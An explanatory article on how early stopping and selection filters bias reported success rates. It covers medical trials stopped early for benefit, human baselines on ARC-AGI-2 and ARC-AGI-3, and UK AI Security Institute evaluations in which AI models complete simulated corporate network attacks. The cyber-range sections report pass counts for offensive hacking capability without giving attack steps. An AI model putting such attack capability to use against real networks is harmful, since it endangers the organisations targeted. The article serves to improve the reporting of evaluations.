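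### What the ratio measures

The ratio of 0.71 is not the bias of a typical trial, because it compares two groups that investigators sorted by their interim results. Consider a trial large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a relative risk of 0.8. It has one interim analysis, halfway through, and stops there if the benefit is at least 2.8 standard errors. These are its typical results, averaged on a logarithmic scale:

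| True relative risk | Chance of stopping early | Result if it stops | Result if it continues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no effect) | 0.3% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 21% | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 96% | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

For the strongest treatment, the trials that stop early estimate the benefit almost exactly. The ratio is still 0.88 because the few trials that continue had unlucky first halves and underestimate the benefit. For the useless treatment, the whole gap is exaggeration, but hardly any trials stop early.

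In the real comparison, the completed trials probably contributed little to the gap, because only 55 of the 424 reported a planned stopping rule, and a trial that can't stop early has no downward bias of this kind. Differences in patients or doses could explain some of the gap, but the ratio for the most closely matched questions was 0.64, which is no closer to 1. The figure of 0.71 therefore mainly measures conditional bias, the bias among trials that stopped early.

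Several statisticians think this bias matters less than it appears to. Bassler and colleagues describe a simulation by Freidlin and Korn, who found that early stopping changes the estimate little when the true effect is large, as in the last row of the table. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney also reviewed cancer trials that stopped or released results early and then kept following their patients. The later results seldom differed substantially from the early ones. Bassler and colleagues reply that neither study covers treatments with little or no effect, where the exaggeration is greatest. The later cancer analyses also include the patients who produced the early results, so the two sets of results would partly agree even if the early ones were exaggerated.

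Steven Goodman, commenting on the simulation, argued that because nobody knows the true effect, an early stop doesn't show that a particular estimate is wrong. Bassler and colleagues accepted this, but pointed out that nobody knows that the estimate is close to the truth either.

Much of the disagreement is over how many of the treatments in trials work. If one in ten has a true relative risk of 0.8 and the others do nothing, about 10% of early stops in the example above would be for useless treatments. If only one in a hundred works, the figure is 55%. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, explicitly assumed that 1% of drugs work about as well as the blood thinner warfarin. They simulated a million trials with randomly chosen true effects, then compared the apparent and true benefits in the trials that crossed a stopping boundary. The result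 of any such simulation depends on the assumed mix of drugs, just as a posterior depends on its prior.

### Keeping the trials in a meta-analysis

The example also supports the argument by Schou and colleagues, described earlier, for keeping trials that stopped early in a meta-analysis. When the true relative risk is 0.8, the trials that continue give 0.82 on their own. Adding the trials that stopped, each with half the weight because it has half the data, brings the pooled result to exactly 0.80. This is Wald's identity applied to trials instead of attempts.

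Bassler and colleagues' data seem to conflict with the claim that including trials that stopped early causes little bias. When they compared these trials with all the trials on the same question, including those that stopped early, the ratio rose from 0.71 to 0.85. Including the early-stopped trials had therefore lowered the pooled relative risk by about a sixth. It also cut the number of questions without a significant benefit from 39 to 16.

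Part of the answer is how the questions were selected. The errors balance out over all questions, including those where no trial had a lucky interim analysis. Bassler and colleagues could use only questions where at least one trial had stopped early, so their sample has a larger share of lucky trials than the literature as a whole. A meta-analyst who takes up a question because a trial made news by stopping early has the same problem, and the pooled estimate may be too favorable even if it includes every trial. Leaving out the trial that stopped early doesn't fix this, for the reason Schou and colleagues give.

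The two sides still disagree. Bassler, Montori and colleagues (2013), in *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit*, maintain that trials that stop early overestimate effects on average, possibly by a lot when events are few. Robertson and colleagues describe some compromises. Walter and colleagues would give separate weights to the trials with and without stopping rules, and Marschner and colleagues offer guidance on sensitivity analyses, which test how far the conclusion depends on the trials that stopped early. A meta-analyst can at least report the result with and without those trials.

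Underestimates also have consequences. GUSTO, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, did not stop early. Marschner and Schou reanalyzed it and concluded that it may have underestimated the benefit of the experimental therapy, making the therapy look less cost-effective than it was.

Early stopping can also hide harms, because a trial that stops once it has shown a benefit may be too small to detect other effects. Robertson and colleagues cite a trial of vitamin E in premature babies that stopped at about half its planned size after finding fewer brain hemorrhages. A later synthesis of the evidence showed that vitamin E increases the risk of sepsis, which the trial had not detected.

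### Three averages for ARC-AGI-2

Chollet and colleagues give three averages for people solving ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The lowest, 62%, covers all attempts, including those at tasks they later discarded. For the tasks they kept, people completed 75% of attempts when the results are aggregated by task, and 66% of attempted test pairs (single grids to fill in) over all attempts. Of the tasks they tested, 68% had one test pair, 29% had two, and the rest had three or four.

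A rule that ended testing at the second solver would produce a gap in this direction, since easy puzzles would get fewer attempts. Chollet and colleagues report no such rule, and their totals are hard to reconcile with one. Participants recorded 8,277 solves across 1,848 different pairs, which is about 4.5 per pair, whereas the rule would have left about two.

Partial credit could explain much more. A task passed the admission filter if at least two people solved one or more of its pairs. If the 75% also includes partly solved tasks, a task with two pairs gives each person two chances. If people solved each pair independently with probability 0.66, they would solve at least one pair in a two-pair task 88% of the time, and the average over all tasks would be 73%. The true increase would be smaller, because someone who sees the rule behind a task will usually solve all of its pairs. If the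 75% includes only complete solutions, this explanation fails, because requiring every pair lowers the average by task.

The filter can also create a gap without any early stopping, because between 2 and 10 people tried each task. A task that two people tried was kept only if both solved it, while one that ten people tried could be kept with a solve rate of 20%. If every task had a true solve rate of 60%, and three people tried half of the tasks and ten tried the other half, then among the tasks with at least two solvers, the average of rates would be 67% and the pooled rate would be 63%. The gap would be wider if harder tasks also had more attempts for some other reason.

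All three explanations may be partly right, and the published averages aren't enough to determine how much each contributes. ARC Prize has released the human testing data, so an analyst could work this out from counts in that data.

### What 100% means on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize's leaderboard lists a human panel at 100% on ARC-AGI-2, which is the share of tasks that at least two people solved, not any of these averages. A panel can reach 100% without any member coming close to it. If ten people each had a 53% chance on every task, at least two of them would solve any given task 99.4% of the time. The corresponding figure for the first ARC-AGI is 98%, the score of one person who attempted all the private tasks.

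The leaderboard scores AI systems on 120 "semi-private" tasks, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished. One outside estimate of how well people do on these tasks uses a chart in Chollet and colleagues' paper that shows how many people solved each one, about 4.8 on average. According to ARC Prize's launch announcement, 9 or 10 people attempted each task on average, so people's average success rate would be 53% or lower.

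That estimate depends on the number of attempts per task. Over all candidates, the paper's totals give 7.3 attempts per test pair. If the semi-private tasks had that many attempts each, 4.8 solvers would mean a success rate of 66%. The true rate could be anywhere between the two estimates, or below both if the chart counts people who solved only part of a task. It is probably lower than the 75% average by task, because Chollet and colleagues put tasks that most people found easy in a public training set and not in the sets they use for scoring.

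Whether AI has matched people on ARC-AGI-2 depends on the baseline. Google's Gemini Deep Think has scored 85%, which is below the panel's 100% but well above the average participant's 53% or 66%, which the system passed some time ago.

Luck in the filter mainly distorts the solve rates of very hard tasks, so it is a smaller problem for this benchmark. But the pool contained many very hard tasks, since more than 300 candidates had fewer than two solvers, by one count from the same chart.

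### Solvable by people, on ARC-AGI-3

For the newer benchmark of small game-like environments, ARC Prize has published the number of plays and solves for each of the 25 public environments. The 342 plays produced 145 solves, a pooled rate of 42%. The average of the 25 separate rates is 45%. Nearly all of the difference comes from one environment, which had 15 solves in 54 plays. Without it, the pooled rate is also 45%. Individual environments range from 2 solves in 14 plays to 10 in 10.

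The claim that people can solve 100% of the benchmark's environments is based on 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, an environment could enter the benchmark only if at least two of its ten testers completed every level, so the 100% was guaranteed before testing began. The final benchmark has 135 environments.

Environments that fell short went back to their developers, who watched replays to see where people got stuck, revised the design and tested it again. This resembles a hidden retry, except that the task changes between tests. A revision that makes an environment clearer can truly raise its solve rate, but one that changes nothing only gives the environment another chance to pass by luck. An environment that 10% of people can solve passes a two-in-ten filter 26% of the time in one round, and 60% of the time if it gets up to three. ARC Prize doesn't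 say how many rounds each environment took, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement was luck.

Excluding some attempts probably also raises the solve rate. Participants earned $5 for each environment they solved, and a few rushed through many environments, abandoning the harder ones. ARC Prize removed those participants' sessions and counted a play as an attempt only if it had more than 30 actions. Both decisions are reasonable for measuring what people can do when they try, but the published counts don't show how much they changed the rate.

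Critics object most to the comparison between people and AI. At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize set the 100% for people beside scores below 1% for the leading AI models, and one critic called this a form of p-hacking, the practice of choosing an analysis to get a desired result. The 100% is the share of environments that at least two people finished, while the AI score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a human baseline, which comes only from people who finished the level. If the model finishes a level in *a* actions and the baseline is *h*, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a limit, so taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. Levels it doesn't finish score zero, and later levels count for more.

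We can estimate from the public table what people would score on the AI scale. The replay scores list the number of levels completed in the top ten plays. Five environments have exactly ten plays, so for those the scores cover everyone. People finished 28 of these 50 plays. With credit for the levels completed in the other 22, the average human score could be at most 67%, even if nobody wasted an action. If the baselines came from the same ten people, the average could not be much below 33%, because the baseline is roughly the median among those who finished a level, so at least half of them must have matched it.

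On the same scale, the average person in these environments would score between about 33% and 67%, not 100%, so the launch comparison overstated the gap, as critics say. But even the lower figure is more than 30 times the best AI score at launch. The AI models were also tested on a harder set of environments, where people would probably score lower too.

ARC Prize's stated "core claim" is more limited than the comparison suggests. The claim is that at least two people, and "typically five or more", out of about ten members of the public beat each environment. In the public table, 16 of the 25 environments have at least five solves. Two successes are enough to support the claim that people can solve an environment, but this doesn't imply that a typical person can solve a typical environment. Selection can't produce a success on an environment that nobody can solve, and accidental successes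 are unlikely because the designers rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

ARC Prize has also changed a part of its scoring that depended on selection. The baseline for each level was originally the second-best human performance, and some of those players had made a lucky early choice. The baseline is now the median performance among players who finished the level. This change and a higher limit on the score for each level together raised overall scores by about half a percentage point.

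### Ten attempts at a cyber range

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability use a simpler design. The main test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each failed to complete it in ten attempts. Because the number of attempts was fixed in advance, the observed pass rate of 0.3 is an unbiased estimate of Mythos Preview's success rate.

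The estimate is unbiased, but ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often the attack would work. With three successes, the 95% interval is 0.07 to 0.65. The result is much better evidence for the claim the institute emphasized, that this was the first model to complete the range at all. One success would have been enough for that claim, just as the two-solver rule is enough to establish solvability.

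AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model, tested a few weeks later, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That is twice the earlier version's 3 of 10, but ten attempts per version are too few to show that the success rate doubled. If nine successes fell at random among 20 attempts, the two groups of ten would differ by at least three successes 37% of the time. With a uniform prior on each version's success rate, the probability that the newer version is better is 0.90. Reliably detecting a difference between success rates of 0.3 and 0.6 takes about 40 attempts for each version.

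Other results make a real improvement more likely. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The average number of steps completed is also informative because it includes progress made in failed attempts, while the pass count treats an attempt that ended at step 31 like one that ended at step 2. In its first ten attempts at The Last Ones, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

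Pooling the two results into 9 of 20 would be wrong, because the two versions are different systems. The success rate p also depends on the token limit (a token is a fragment of text that the model reads or writes). The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that performance was still improving at that limit, so p is the model's success rate only at that limit. The institute states the number of runs and the limit for each model. Some older models had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only 5 of up to 100 million.

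By December 2026 these ranges had become too easy for the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-defended network that two OpenAI models broke into. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The 95% intervals for their success rates start at 0.74 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.72 for GPT-6 Astra.

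The institute describes the fault as unrelated to how the attack was going, in which case leaving out the interrupted run does not bias the success rate. If long runs that were making little progress were more likely to hit such a fault, the omission would raise the rate. Counting the run as a failure gives 11 of 12 and reduces the lower end of the interval to 0.62. A setup error matters more for interpreting the rates, because it gave both models more access to the internal network than the researchers had planned. The rates therefore apply to an easier task than the intended one.

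### What a report has to state

In each of these cases, a reader who wants the success rate needs certain facts that a single percentage leaves out:

1. What counts as an attempt and as a pass, with any limit on time or tokens, and which attempts the evaluator excluded. Partial credit alone could account for much of the gap between 66% and 75% on ARC-AGI-2.
2. The number of passes and attempts for each task. Without the attempts, the semi-private human average could be 53% or 66%.
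3. The stopping rule, including the planned number of attempts and any threshold or cap, and the reason each test ended.
4. Everything the evaluator rejected or repeated, with the results. For ARC-AGI-3, this would mean the counts for discarded environments and for the earlier versions of revised ones.
5. Who or what made each attempt. For an AI system, this means the exact version, and for people, how the evaluator recruited them and whether anyone tried the same task twice.
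6. How the headline figure combines the tasks, and which tasks it covers.

The first three items are enough to estimate p for a single task if the evaluator hid no retries, the attempts were independent and p stayed the same. Readers can use the fourth to decide whether to divide the likelihood by the chance of selection, and the fifth to check whether the attempts were dependent or p changed. They need the sixth to know what an average across tasks represents, though it doesn't affect the success rate of any one task.

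Published reports often fail on the third item even in medicine, where reporting standards are strict. Of the 143 trials in the review by Montori and colleagues, 28 didn't report the planned sample size, 45 didn't identify the interim analysis at which they stopped, 48 didn't report whether a stopping rule had informed the decision, and 129 didn't report an analysis that adjusted for early stopping. Only 6% of the trials reported all four.

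*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a reporting standard for randomized trials, tells investigators to report why a trial ended early, who decided to end it and what part the funder played. The same questions apply to AI evaluations, since a developer that tests its own model can also choose when to stop. AISI's early-stopping tool, optstop, automatically logs each stopping decision and the reason for it. In its "shadow mode", the full evaluation continues and the tool reports when it would have stopped. The evaluator can then measure the effect of stopping directly by comparing the shortened record with the complete one.

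ARC Prize released step-by-step replays of all 342 plays for the public part of ARC-AGI-3, so outsiders can apply their own definition of a pass and recalculate the averages. The replays cover only environments that passed the filter, so outsiders can't use them to find out how many people failed at the ones ARC Prize rejected.
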